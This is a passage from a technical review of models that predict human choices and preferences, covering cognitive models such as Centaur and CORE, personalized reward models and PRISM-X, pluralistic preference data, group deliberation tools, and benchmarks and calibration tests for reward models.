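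These models therefore depended heavily on what participants saw and how their choices turned out. Xie and Zhu's result held for the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not on average. The negative values mean that the models did worse than guessing, probably because they made confident predictions from a kind of text absent from their training data. A model trained on choices alone might predict better, so the test does not measure how much information past choices contain.

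Centaur's creators do not seem to have replied directly to these critics. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response when it published its article. Some of the creators later tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data, using Psych-201, a larger collection with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur predicted people's responses on these tasks better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This supports the claim that some of Centaur's learning carries over to new tasks, but it does not show which information the model uses.

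The same paper found that language models that companies had further trained as assistants or reasoners predicted human choices slightly worse than their base models did. The gap was wider in newer generations of Qwen. Training a model to give correct answers can make it worse at predicting people's mistakes, so a base model is the better starting point for predicting human choices.

### When size matters, and when it doesn't

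Oh and Gobet found that model size made little difference in predicting new participants in familiar experiments. Their eight main models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had losses between 0.509 and 0.537. With larger adapters, the 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters.

On 18 new experiments, the losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models did clearly better. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat a Qwen3 14B that had not been fine-tuned. A larger general model may therefore predict a new kind of decision better than a small one trained on other decisions.

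Adding more participants brought diminishing returns. Four successive doublings of the data, each adding people but no new experiments, cut the largest model's loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but they did not test this.

Two of Centaur's creators then built a far smaller model that often predicts better. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, designed CORE around established ideas from psychology. Each of its layers keeps a memory matrix $H$ and updates it after every input:

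$$H_t = H_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t) + \mathrm{diag}(\beta_t)\, v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The factors in $\alpha_t$ make old associations fade, those in $\beta_t$ control how strongly the model stores new ones, and $k_t$ is the key for retrieving them later. The stored value $v_t$ is the difference between the input and the memory's prediction, so a surprising outcome changes the memory more than an expected one.

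Binz and Schulz trained CORE on 7 million choices from 137 experiments. CORE has about 1/100,000 as many parameters as Centaur, yet it predicted held-out choices better in 47 of 62 studies. Centaur may have been at a disadvantage because its original training data covered only part of this collection. In a fairer comparison, with an ordinary transformer of matched configuration, CORE did better in all 62 studies and its total loss was 20% lower. Developers with many recorded choices from a narrow set of tasks may therefore gain more from a suitable design than from a larger network.

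### Predicting a choice and behaving like a person

Musslick (2025) stresses that a model can predict each next choice well without producing realistic behavior. Suppose people repeat their last choice 80% of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat is right 80% of the time, but if it were given its own predictions in place of people's past choices, it would make the same choice forever.

Binz and colleagues fed Centaur's own choices back to it in three tasks. In one, where people balance exploring two options against choosing the better one, it earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people. But critics pointed to its superhuman digit recall and reaction times, O'Grady (2025) reports in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*.

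CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original experiments had found in people. It reproduced all 11 effects about exploration but only 7 of 12 in language and social judgment, which often depend on knowledge from outside the laboratory. It also failed to reproduce a consumer-choice effect in which adding an inferior third option makes people favor quality over price. Starting from a language model supplies some of this outside knowledge but does not guarantee that a model will answer as people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that the models it tested, including Centaur, did not consistently match people's answers when the researchers reworded moral scenarios.

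Psych-101 and Psych-201 also cannot show whether someone who gambles cautiously shops cautiously too, because they do not link a person's data across experiments. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses a dataset that does. Its model predicts what a person will do in one task from their choices in another.

### Judging a whole sequence of actions

Sometimes a person judges a whole series of actions, such as a clip of a robot at work. In the 2017 robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave every moment a reward and added up the rewards. *Preference Transformer*, published in 2023, replaced this sum with a weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t r_t$, in which a transformer computes both the weights $w_t$ and the rewards $r_t$ from the sequence.

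Suppose a robot in one clip carries a cup smoothly for nine moments, each with a reward of 0.2, then drops it, for a reward of −1 and a total of 0.8. In a second clip, a robot moves clumsily but keeps hold of the cup, earning 0.05 in each of ten moments, for a total of 0.5. A model that weights every moment equally predicts a 57% chance that the first clip is preferred. If the drop has a weight of 3 and every other moment has a weight of 1, the first clip's total falls to −1.2 and its chance of being preferred falls to 15%.

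An equal-weight model could also learn a larger penalty for dropping things. But if it scores each moment in isolation, it cannot make that penalty depend on earlier events, such as whether the robot had just filled the cup. Using real human preferences, the Preference Transformer solved several control tasks that earlier methods failed to solve, and its attention gave more weight to critical events in the clips.

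### What a choice leaves out

People can choose only from what they see. Suppose an app recommends one film to 100,000 people, of whom 5% watch it, and another to 5,000 people, of whom 20% watch it. The first film has 5,000 viewers and the second has 1,000. A model trained for retrieval predicts which film someone will watch next, so it will tend to give the first film a higher probability, mostly because the app recommended it to more people. A model trained for ranking predicts whether someone will watch a film that the app has recommended to them, so it can learn the rates of 5% and 20%.

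Those rates can still be misleading, because the app may have shown the second film only to people likely to enjoy it, and the log contains no responses from anyone else. If the next model recommends the film to the same sort of people, its training data will have the same gap. Recommending some films at random would help to fill it, though some of those recommendations would be poor. The Netflix test on hidden predictions has a similar limitation, because its users were responding to the existing system's recommendations.

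A click also doesn't show why someone clicked. A reader may finish an article because it is useful or because it makes her angry, and the log is the same in both cases. In a psychology experiment that pays for points, a participant's choice of slot machine shows which machine they expect to pay more, not which one they like.

Recommenders can treat only some actions as approval. Zhai and colleagues' retrieval method uses an item as a target only if the user responded positively to it, and the weight $r_i$ in the Netflix loss can reflect watch time or whether the viewer finished the title. The builder still has to decide which actions count as positive. Zhai and colleagues hope that training on long histories will help recommenders connect short-term choices with long-term outcomes and so reduce clickbait, but their live tests measured engagement and consumption.

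To predict considered judgments, a builder has to ask some people afterwards what they thought. The builder could then pretrain on the action log, as others have done with forum votes, and fine-tune on those answers. Votes from some forums transferred poorly, so the builder should check that pretraining on clicks improves predictions of the answers before paying for a larger log.

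## Predicting particular people and groups

When 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a model trained on their pooled judgments can learn the split but not which people prefer which answer. The lowest loss it can reach is 0.67, barely better than guessing. A model that predicted each person's choice could bring the loss close to zero.

The minority does even worse if a system uses only the answer the model scores highest. Best-of-N sampling would give everyone A, which suits only the 60% who prefer it. Answering A to a random 60% of requests and B to the rest would suit fewer people overall (52%), but the minority would get the answer it prefers 40% of the time.

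How much this matters depends on whether the same people are always in the minority. Over ten questions that each split people 60/40, a typical person loses four times if their views on the questions are unrelated. If the same 40% are in the minority every time, they lose all ten and everyone else loses none. The pooled model predicts 60% in both cases. A person's earlier choices help to predict the next one only in the second case, so individual prediction can help most when pooling is worst for the minority.

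Partial knowledge about a person also helps. Suppose 80% of people under 40 prefer A, but only 40% of older people do, and the two groups are equal in size. Giving everyone A suits 60% of people, while giving each group its own favorite suits 70%. The second approach still fails 20% of the younger group and 40% of the older group.

### Telling the model who is judging

To predict a particular person $u$, the builder replaces the score $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y,u)$ and gives the transformer some information about $u$. The most direct way is an identifier with its own learned vectors, much like the vectors that recommenders learn for items. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, placed ten such vectors in front of each prompt, where the transformer's attention treats them like ten extra tokens. In the model they used, Llama 3.1 8B, ten vectors contain about 41,000 numbers, far too many to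 learn from one person's judgments. Each person's vectors are therefore a weighted mixture of $K$ shared sets:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k} V_k$$

Training learns the sets $V_k$ from everyone and only the $K$ weights from one person. Kirk and colleagues trained a policy this way with a version of DPO, which learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss for user $u$ is

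$$L(u) = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x,u)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x,u)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again. A response's score is the logarithm of its probability under the policy $\pi$ for this user divided by its probability under the starting policy $\pi_0$. The full loss is $\alpha L(u) + (1-\alpha)L(u_0)$, where $u_0$ is a generic user, so every comparison also trains a set of generic vectors. Someone who joins after training gets those vectors until the builder retrains the model.

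A second approach infers a newcomer's vector from a few judgments while the rest of the model stays fixed. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes one such design, PAL, which represents each person as a mixture of typical raters, or prototypes. For example, a prototype who likes short answers might score a short answer 2 and a long one −1, while a prototype who likes detail does the reverse. A person who is 70% the first and 30% the second scores the short answer 1.1 and the long one −0.1, which gives a 77% chance of choosing the short one. With two prototypes, the model needs to estimate only one number for a new person.

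A model trained on earlier raters' choices can represent only the differences those choices revealed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when a population of users is varied enough for a model to serve new users. If all the earlier raters cared equally about accuracy and brevity, their choices would reveal only the combined effect of the two, however many raters there were. The model could then not serve a new user who cares only about brevity.

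The remaining methods put text about the person into the prompt, so they need no new training:

- **Past judgments.** *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025) gives a language model a user's earlier reviews, which help it predict that user's ratings. A review says why someone disliked a product, which a rating of two stars does not.
- **A written description.** The person can write one, or a language model can infer one from their choices. According to *EpiPersona* (2026), SynthesizeMe has a model reason about a small number of a user's interactions, then checks the inferred preferences against other judgments before turning them into a persona.
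- **Demographic facts**, such as age, gender and employment status.

### How much each method needs from one person

The methods differ most in what they require from somebody new.

| Method | Needed from a new person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned identifier | Dozens of judgments and further training | Newcomers get the pooled prediction |
| Inferred vector | A few judgments | Misses differences that earlier raters did not show |
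| Past judgments in the prompt | A few judgments or reviews | The model must reread them for every prediction |
| Written description | A few sentences, or some judgments to infer them from | People may describe their own taste badly |
| Demographic facts | No judgments | Ignores differences within a group |

A rough calculation suggests that a description of a user helps less as more of their choices are observed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the people who repeated their comparisons chose the same response 68% of the time. If they picked their real favorite with the same probability on both occasions, that probability was 80%, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. For a user who prefers either short answers or long ones, each choice of a short answer then multiplies the odds that they prefer short ones by four. Starting from even odds, the probability that they prefer short answers is 80%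 after one such choice, 94% after two and 98% after three. If a description has already raised the probability to 70%, the figures are 90%, 97% and 99%.

On this single question, the description is about as informative as 0.6 of a choice, and its advantage almost disappears after three choices. But people differ in many ways, and a few sentences can cover several of them, while a choice may reveal only one. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) builds on this idea by having a language model read whatever is known about a user and make starting estimates of the coefficients in a choice model, such as how much the user would pay to save time. The user's actual choices can then correct these estimates.

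Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, tested how long text keeps its advantage by comparing three records of the same users' preferences. The first was a matrix of users and items, which collaborative filtering uses to predict a person's response from the responses of people with similar histories. The second was a free-form text profile of what each user likes. The third was a table of features that a person can read and check, which a language model produced from each profile.

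Predictors that used the text did substantially better than collaborative filtering when users had little history. This was expected, because a new user's row in the matrix is nearly empty, and *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, 2023) had already found written preferences competitive in that situation. More surprisingly, text remained competitive as histories grew. Given the calculation above, we would expect its advantage to disappear, so the profiles must contain a good deal that is slow to learn from choices. The table of features kept most of the text's predictive power, so a builder can use a simple model whose predictions can be explained without losing much accuracy.

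Simple combinations of all three records consistently did best. Predictions from text and predictions from histories seem to be wrong in different ways. A profile may describe someone as liking slow, quiet films, while the matrix shows that people with a similar history also finish a particular noisy comedy, for reasons nobody has described. Builders should therefore use both kinds of record when they have them, and start by asking new users to describe what they like when they have neither.

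### A test on the people themselves

PRISM-X studies personalization with real people, while most research on the subject uses language models to simulate users. It builds on *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In 2023, the dataset's 1,500 participants in 75 countries described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI to behave, then talked to language models and rated the replies. They gave 68,371 ratings in 8,011 conversations, or about 46 ratings and five conversations per person.

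Two years later, 530 of the PRISM participants came back. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which: Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it, a version fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM judgments, a version with learned vectors for each person, and a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt. The table shows how often people chose each model's first response. It also compares each model's later ratings, and the weekly price people said they would pay for it, with those for the original Llama.

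| Model | First response chosen | Rating (0–100 scale) | Weekly price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled judgments | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training supplied about three-quarters of the gain in ratings. The personal vectors added another 1.5 points, a difference that was statistically significant in the ratings but not in people's rankings of the four models. The gap may be small partly because prompts already contain information about their writers. People who ask for help with a prayer probably want different answers from people who ask for help with a protest sign, and a pooled model can learn that without knowing who is asking.

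People also tended to choose longer responses. Each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57, and both fine-tuned models wrote longer responses than Llama. After Kirk and colleagues corrected for length, the model with personal vectors kept a significant advantage over Llama, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The personal vectors therefore seem to do more than lengthen responses.

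The result for descriptions is less discouraging than it looks, because much of the penalty comes from response length. Those models wrote the shortest responses, averaging 262 characters at first compared with 306 for ordinary Llama. They also had not been fine-tuned on PRISM judgments. A fairer test would put the description into the pooled model's prompt, which the experiment did not do.

Demographic facts were evidently a poor substitute for a person's stated preferences, although Kirk and colleagues call the differences between their prompting conditions minimal. Models that received only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment status, had an average rating of 52. Models that also received a summary of the person's stated preferences and past conversations averaged 59. The personal vectors averaged 65, but their gain over ordinary Llama was smaller than the seven-point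 difference between the two kinds of description.

Participants' stated preferences also lasted. When they reread what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though their use of AI had changed a great deal since. They also rated methods based on stated preferences or explicit judgments as more acceptable (an average of 74 on a 100-point scale) than methods that infer preferences from data such as demographics or chat history (53).

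Reward models trained on pooled judgments do badly when two answers differ only in how well they suit a user's taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs responses of equal general quality, only one of which meets a particular user's needs, and finds that leading reward models struggle to pick that one. The Skywork models also struggled with personalized answers.

### Giving people something to disagree about

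The PRISM data may also explain why the gain from personal vectors is small. If the four responses a person sees are nearly alike, no method of conditioning can learn much about that person from their choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot user who is struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith and others want a secular one, but a builder who samples only secular answers can't learn which people want which.

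To find out how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three were written to express different values (for instance, one traditional, one secular and one balanced), and the fourth was a language model's default answer. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the answers of 21 leading language models to the same prompts did not. In English, nearly all the models favored secular values over tradition and self-expression over security. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions.

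Preference datasets are similarly uniform because their responses come from such models. When a model wrote four answers independently, an average of only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. A rater who judged 20 sets would have about three chances to show a preference for traditional answers. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn these differences in values from the responses in PRISM, even though 21 different models wrote those responses.

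They remedy this by having one model write all four responses together, instructing it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, so the same rater would have about 12 chances instead of three. The share with an answer stressing security rose from 30% to 53%. Every training method they tried then learned the four kinds of values better, and one model used this way did better than independent samples from 21 models.

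The researchers used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from raters in the same five countries. Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing, which gives a model some of the reasons behind them. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so developers can estimate how opinion is divided on a question as well as what one person prefers. Raters showed almost no preference for agreeable responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that in the English part of the dataset, they chose the more agreeable response in 16.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 15.7%.

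### Choosing one answer for a group

A builder who has a model of each person can use one policy to serve many people. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) suggests best-of-N sampling in which each user's reward model picks the response. This does not work for a group that needs a joint statement, because its members must all share one response.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), uses predictions of individual preferences to help small groups find common ground. Each member first writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A personalized reward model then uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. A voting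 rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner. The members write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system uses them to produce a revised statement.

Here the person's written opinion serves as their description. Because it addresses the question at issue, the model can predict a ranking without any record of the person's past choices. In experiments with more than 5,700 participants in total, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and members of a group often moved towards a shared position.

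Predicting each person's preferences does not by itself protect a minority. If three members of a group rank the drafts A, C, B and the other two rank them B, C, A, the Schulze method selects A, because three of the five prefer it to each alternative. The other two get the draft they like least. A rule that avoids last choices would select C. Under the Schulze method, the minority's outcome therefore depends on the drafts. The Habermas Machine's drafts draw on everyone's opinions and criticisms, and the study found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority.

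Researchers later looked for ways to predict agreement with any text, so that a group is not limited to a fixed list of options. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) start from embeddings, which represent texts as points in space. If distance measured disagreement, finding a fair statement would resemble choosing a site for a fire station that is close to everyone, which is a well-studied problem. But ordinary embeddings place texts with similar meanings close together. "The city should build more housing downtown" and "the city should build no more housing downtown" may end up close together because they share a topic and most of their words, even though anyone who agrees with one will reject the other. They find that ordinary embeddings capture preferences only coarsely, so such methods need embeddings in which distance reflects disagreement.

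### What agreement with an average hides

Many studies test only whether a model matches a population as a whole. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, for example, compares 75 model configurations with human choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. The human data came from the Moral Machine, a website that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world. Each model made choices in 5,000 or 10,000 scenarios that varied nine factors, including the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. The study computed how much each factor shifted the model's choices. If a model spares a group 75% of the time when it is young and 25% of the time when it is old, the effect of youth is 0.5. The study then measured the distance between the model's vector of nine effects and the human vector.

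The models' distance from the human averages fell slowly with size, in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.10. At that rate, halving the distance would take about a thousand times as many parameters. The fitted curve falls by only 56% between the smallest model and the largest. Models that reasoned before answering were closer to the human averages, and the difference was greatest among small models. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study had little chance of detecting a trend over time.

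This comparison uses only one human vector, the average over everyone. If half of all people give legal crossing an effect of 0.6 and the other half ignore it, the average is 0.3. A model with an effect of 0.3 then has a distance of zero although it matches nobody, while a model with an effect of 0.6 has a larger distance although it matches half of the people exactly. The larger models also resembled one another more closely, which could mean that they are converging on the average view or just that they are more consistent. Neither explanation would show that they can predict how views differ between countries or people.

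A model can do well on a test of individual choices by knowing only what most people prefer. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two described lives they would rather have. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model could do this without knowing anything about the individual, because the majority's choice matches a random person's choice more often than a second random person's choice does.

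PRISM-X measured how accurately GPT-4o predicted both overall and individual preferences for the same people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics and written statements, and rank the four models. Over all the trials, the simulated and human rankings agreed closely on how popular each model was, with a correlation of 0.99 when GPT-4o read the participant's own conversations and 0.98 when it held new ones. But GPT-4o named the individual's favorite only 40.1% of the time when it read their conversations and 32.3% when it held new ones. Guessing at random would be right 25% of the time, and people's own ratings identified the model they ranked first 68.8% of the time. Judging by the odds in the human results, always naming the most popular model, the one with personal vectors, would be right about 33% of the time. So when GPT-4o held new conversations,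 it predicted people's favorites no better than this, even with the information it had about each person.

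## Testing a preference model

Builders should run the quickest tests of a preference model first, because a model that fails one is seldom worth a slower test. Measuring accuracy on stored comparisons takes minutes, while training a policy with the model and asking people about the results can take weeks.

### Held-out comparisons

The first test is accuracy on comparisons that the builder kept out of training. The split should be by prompt, because comparisons that share a prompt often share a response, and a model can do well on them by memorizing that response. The builder should then compare the model's accuracy with the ceiling set by raters' disagreement and with the accuracy of a trivial rule, such as always choosing the longer response. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) applied that rule to four public sets of pairs and found it right only 42% to 47% of the time, so a preference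 for length would not help a model on those sets.

Two versions of a model should be tested on the same comparisons. Suppose they disagree on 200 out of 2,000, and version A is right on 115 of those and version B on 85. A's accuracy is 1.5 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.7, so the lead is probably real. If each version had been tested on a separate set of 2,000 comparisons, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the same lead could easily be due to chance.

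### New prompts and new policies

A preference model that does well on held-out data may not do well on other data. Nandakishore used 10,000 of Skywork's comparisons to train new output layers for CLM-v0.1-8B, an open model that picks answers by comparing embeddings. The new layers raised accuracy on held-out comparisons of the same kind from 62.3% to 76.4%, but accuracy on RewardBench fell from 54.9% to 52.1%. On three other sets of pairs, accuracy rose, but only to between 53.5% and 64.7%.

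The most relevant second test uses new prompts from the intended users and responses from models that did not contribute to the preference model's training data. Public benchmarks are an easier substitute. They differ from one another in who or what decided which response is better.

| Benchmark | Contents | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts in six areas, mostly with one good response and three worse ones | Language models, programs, deliberate flaws and human checks, depending on the area |
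| PPE | Chatbot conversations, plus questions on science, mathematics, code and exact instructions | Human votes for the conversations, automatic checks for the questions |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts on chat, mathematics, code and safety, with responses in several styles | Deliberate flaws, such as a small but decisive error |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 real-world scenarios | Human or language-model judgments |
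| JudgeBench | Two responses from the same model to a hard question | Known correct answers |

The count for RM-Bench comes from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the description of JudgeBench from *FastGuide* (2026), and the number of RMB scenarios from *UXBench Pro* (2026).

About 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) came from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from tests of language models, and those prompts may also appear in training data. The labeling method varies by area. For factuality, two language models judged each response, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. For exact instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", programs checked the responses. For Focus, a language model altered the request slightly, and the answers to the altered request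 served as the worse responses to the original.

Some parts of the test sets are small. The exact-instruction area has 160 prompts, so a score of 66% is uncertain by about seven points either way. JudgeBench's published coding scores are all consistent with a set of 42 pairs, in which each pair would change the score by 2.4 points.

### What Skywork's comparison found

The first RewardBench, released in 2024, soon became the usual test for reward models. It has about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared 31 leading open reward models on it and on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, average scores on the newer benchmarks did not rise consistently. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored 95.0 on RewardBench, while GPT-4o scored 86.7. On the six other measures in the team's main table, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2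 averaged 67.0 and GPT-4o averaged 67.7.

Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data, so the ranking contained far fewer independent attempts than it seemed to. Several teams modified the loss function of one 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, and all their versions had lower average scores than the original. Malik and colleagues suspect that developers had partly tuned their models to RewardBench. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the benchmark's successor.

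### The leading scores in 2026

Skywork-Reward-V2, from 2025, still led much of the field in 2026. For an October 2026 study, Nandakishore needed the best open scalar model with at most 8 billion parameters, and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama version still ranked first in that group on RewardBench 2's leaderboard. The next table compares this version with an experimental one, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, and with other strong systems.

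| Benchmark | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Experimental version | Another strong system |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 86.0 (Skill-RM) |
| PPE, human votes | 77.3 | 79.8 | 67.7 (GPT-4o) |
| PPE, checkable answers | 83.4 | 87.2 | 73.7 (J1 70B, 32 votes) |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 96.0 | 91.5 (Skill-RM) |
| RMB | 86.4 | 89.3 | 78.2 (diffusion reward model) |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 (OpenRS) |

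In June, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced Skill-RM, which gives a general language model a library of checklists, criteria and tools for judging. Its score of 86.0 and OpenRS's 93.1 both relied on material for individual test items, which a scalar model does not get. Without that material, Skill-RM scored 85.0 on RewardBench 2. None of these comparisons includes the strongest general models released in autumn 2026, which may well score higher.

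Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists 188 tested systems and classes the benchmark as not yet saturated. The main weakness is in judging how well responses follow exact instructions, and a high average score can hide this from a builder who needs that ability. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 in this area, while a judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) scored 81.9. The gap is wider on IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a model can rank responses by how well they follow instructions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.133 for the Skywork model and 0.524 for Skill-RM, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one.

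The row for PPE's human votes is the most relevant to forecasting human choices. The other rows mostly measure whether a model can find a response that is better by the benchmark's design.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives the predicted winner an 80% chance in each of 100 comparisons, about 80 of those predictions should be correct, and anything from 72 to 88 is within normal chance variation. If only 65 are correct, the model is overconfident.

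The usual summary is the expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives the standard recipe, which sorts predictions into bins of similar probability and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert f_m - \bar p_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ the total, $\bar p_m$ the bin's average prediction and $f_m$ the share that came true. Suppose the model also made 100 predictions at 60%, of which 58 came true. Its error is then $0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.085$.

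Builders can often fix overconfidence easily by dividing every score difference by one number, called a temperature, which they choose using separate comparisons. A temperature of 2.24 lowers the 80% predictions to 65% and the 60% predictions to 55%, which cuts the error to about 0.02 without changing accuracy.

A model can be well calibrated without being useful, since one that gave every pair 50% would be perfectly calibrated. Applying a single temperature of about 20 cut the calibration error of CLM-v0.1-8B on six benchmarks from between 0.24 and 0.40 to at most 0.06, but the model still did no better than chance on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

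Averages can also hide errors that cancel out, as Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) show with weather forecasts in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. A preference model might predict 80% for both code and poetry but be right 95% of the time on code and 65% on poetry. With equal numbers of each, its average accuracy would match its predictions, so builders should check each type of prompt separately. Thies and colleagues also found that on RewardBench 2, better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was imperfect. That benchmark has a correct choice by design, so a model could be certain and right every time. The same certainty would be a mistake on questions of taste, and only human votes can reveal that mistake.

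With useful probabilities, a builder can also decide when to ask a person instead. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a model that produces many possible scores for each response, and they measured uncertainty by how much the scores of two responses overlapped. When they set aside the most uncertain 30% of RMB's helpfulness pairs, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1%.

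### Changes of style

RM-Bench separates substance from style by presenting the same content in plainer and more polished forms. The correct response is more polished than the wrong one in easy pairs, equally polished in normal pairs, and less polished in hard pairs. The accuracies below come from Liu and colleagues.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
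| INF-ORM, 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The earlier Skywork model was less accurate than random guessing on hard pairs. Builders should check accuracy at all three difficulty levels, because an average can hide large changes. For example, a debiasing method in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard pairs from 42.4% to 52.6% but lowered it on easy pairs from 87.6% to 82.0%, while the average rose by only 1.7 points.

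People like attractive formatting, so a model that forecasts their preferences should respond to style about as much as they do. To check this, developers can lengthen or reformat some responses without changing their content, show both versions to raters, and compare the shift in the raters' choices with the shift in the model's predictions.

A model that reads both responses together also needs testing with the responses in both orders. In Nandakishore's experiments, a generative judge with 8 billion parameters changed its choice on 21.9% of items when the order was reversed. The Skywork model, which scores each response separately, did so on 0.2%.

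### Choosing among many responses

Best-of-N sampling requires a preference model to find the best response in a group, which is harder than picking the better of two. A model with an independent 90% chance of ranking the best response above each of three others would pick the best of four only 73% of the time. In practice, errors cluster on difficult prompts. Nandakishore's generative judge was right on 75.8% of RewardBench 2's pairs, which would imply 44% on groups of four if the errors were independent, but it scored 67.5%. Pairwise accuracy therefore cannot replace a direct test of picking the best response from a group.

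RewardBench 2 also includes questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Its scoring rule penalizes a model if its scores for correct answers differ from each other by more than they differ from the scores for wrong answers. Suppose a model scores "red" at 3, "green" at 1 and "brown" at 0.5. Both correct answers score higher than the wrong one, but the gap between them is four times the gap between "green" and "brown". Training a policy on these scores would do more to make it always say "red" than to stop it saying "brown".

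The builder should then increase N, the number of candidate responses, and check whether the chosen responses keep improving. On PPE's checkable questions, Wang, He and colleagues' model picked correct responses 51.2% of the time with two candidates, 56.2% with eight and 57.6% with 32. Some other models leveled off or got worse at large N. All of Liu and colleagues' models improved, except the 1.7-billion-parameter one on graduate-level science questions.

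Such curves need to be compared with an upper limit, which is how often the group contains a correct response. In one of Chen, Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used school mathematics problems with ten candidate responses each, a perfect selector would have scored 97.9%. An untrained judge scored 97.7%, so the test could not distinguish between good selectors.

### The quality of the resulting policy

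The last test is whether using the model improves the responses people receive. Benchmark scores predict this well for best-of-N sampling, in which the model picks the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

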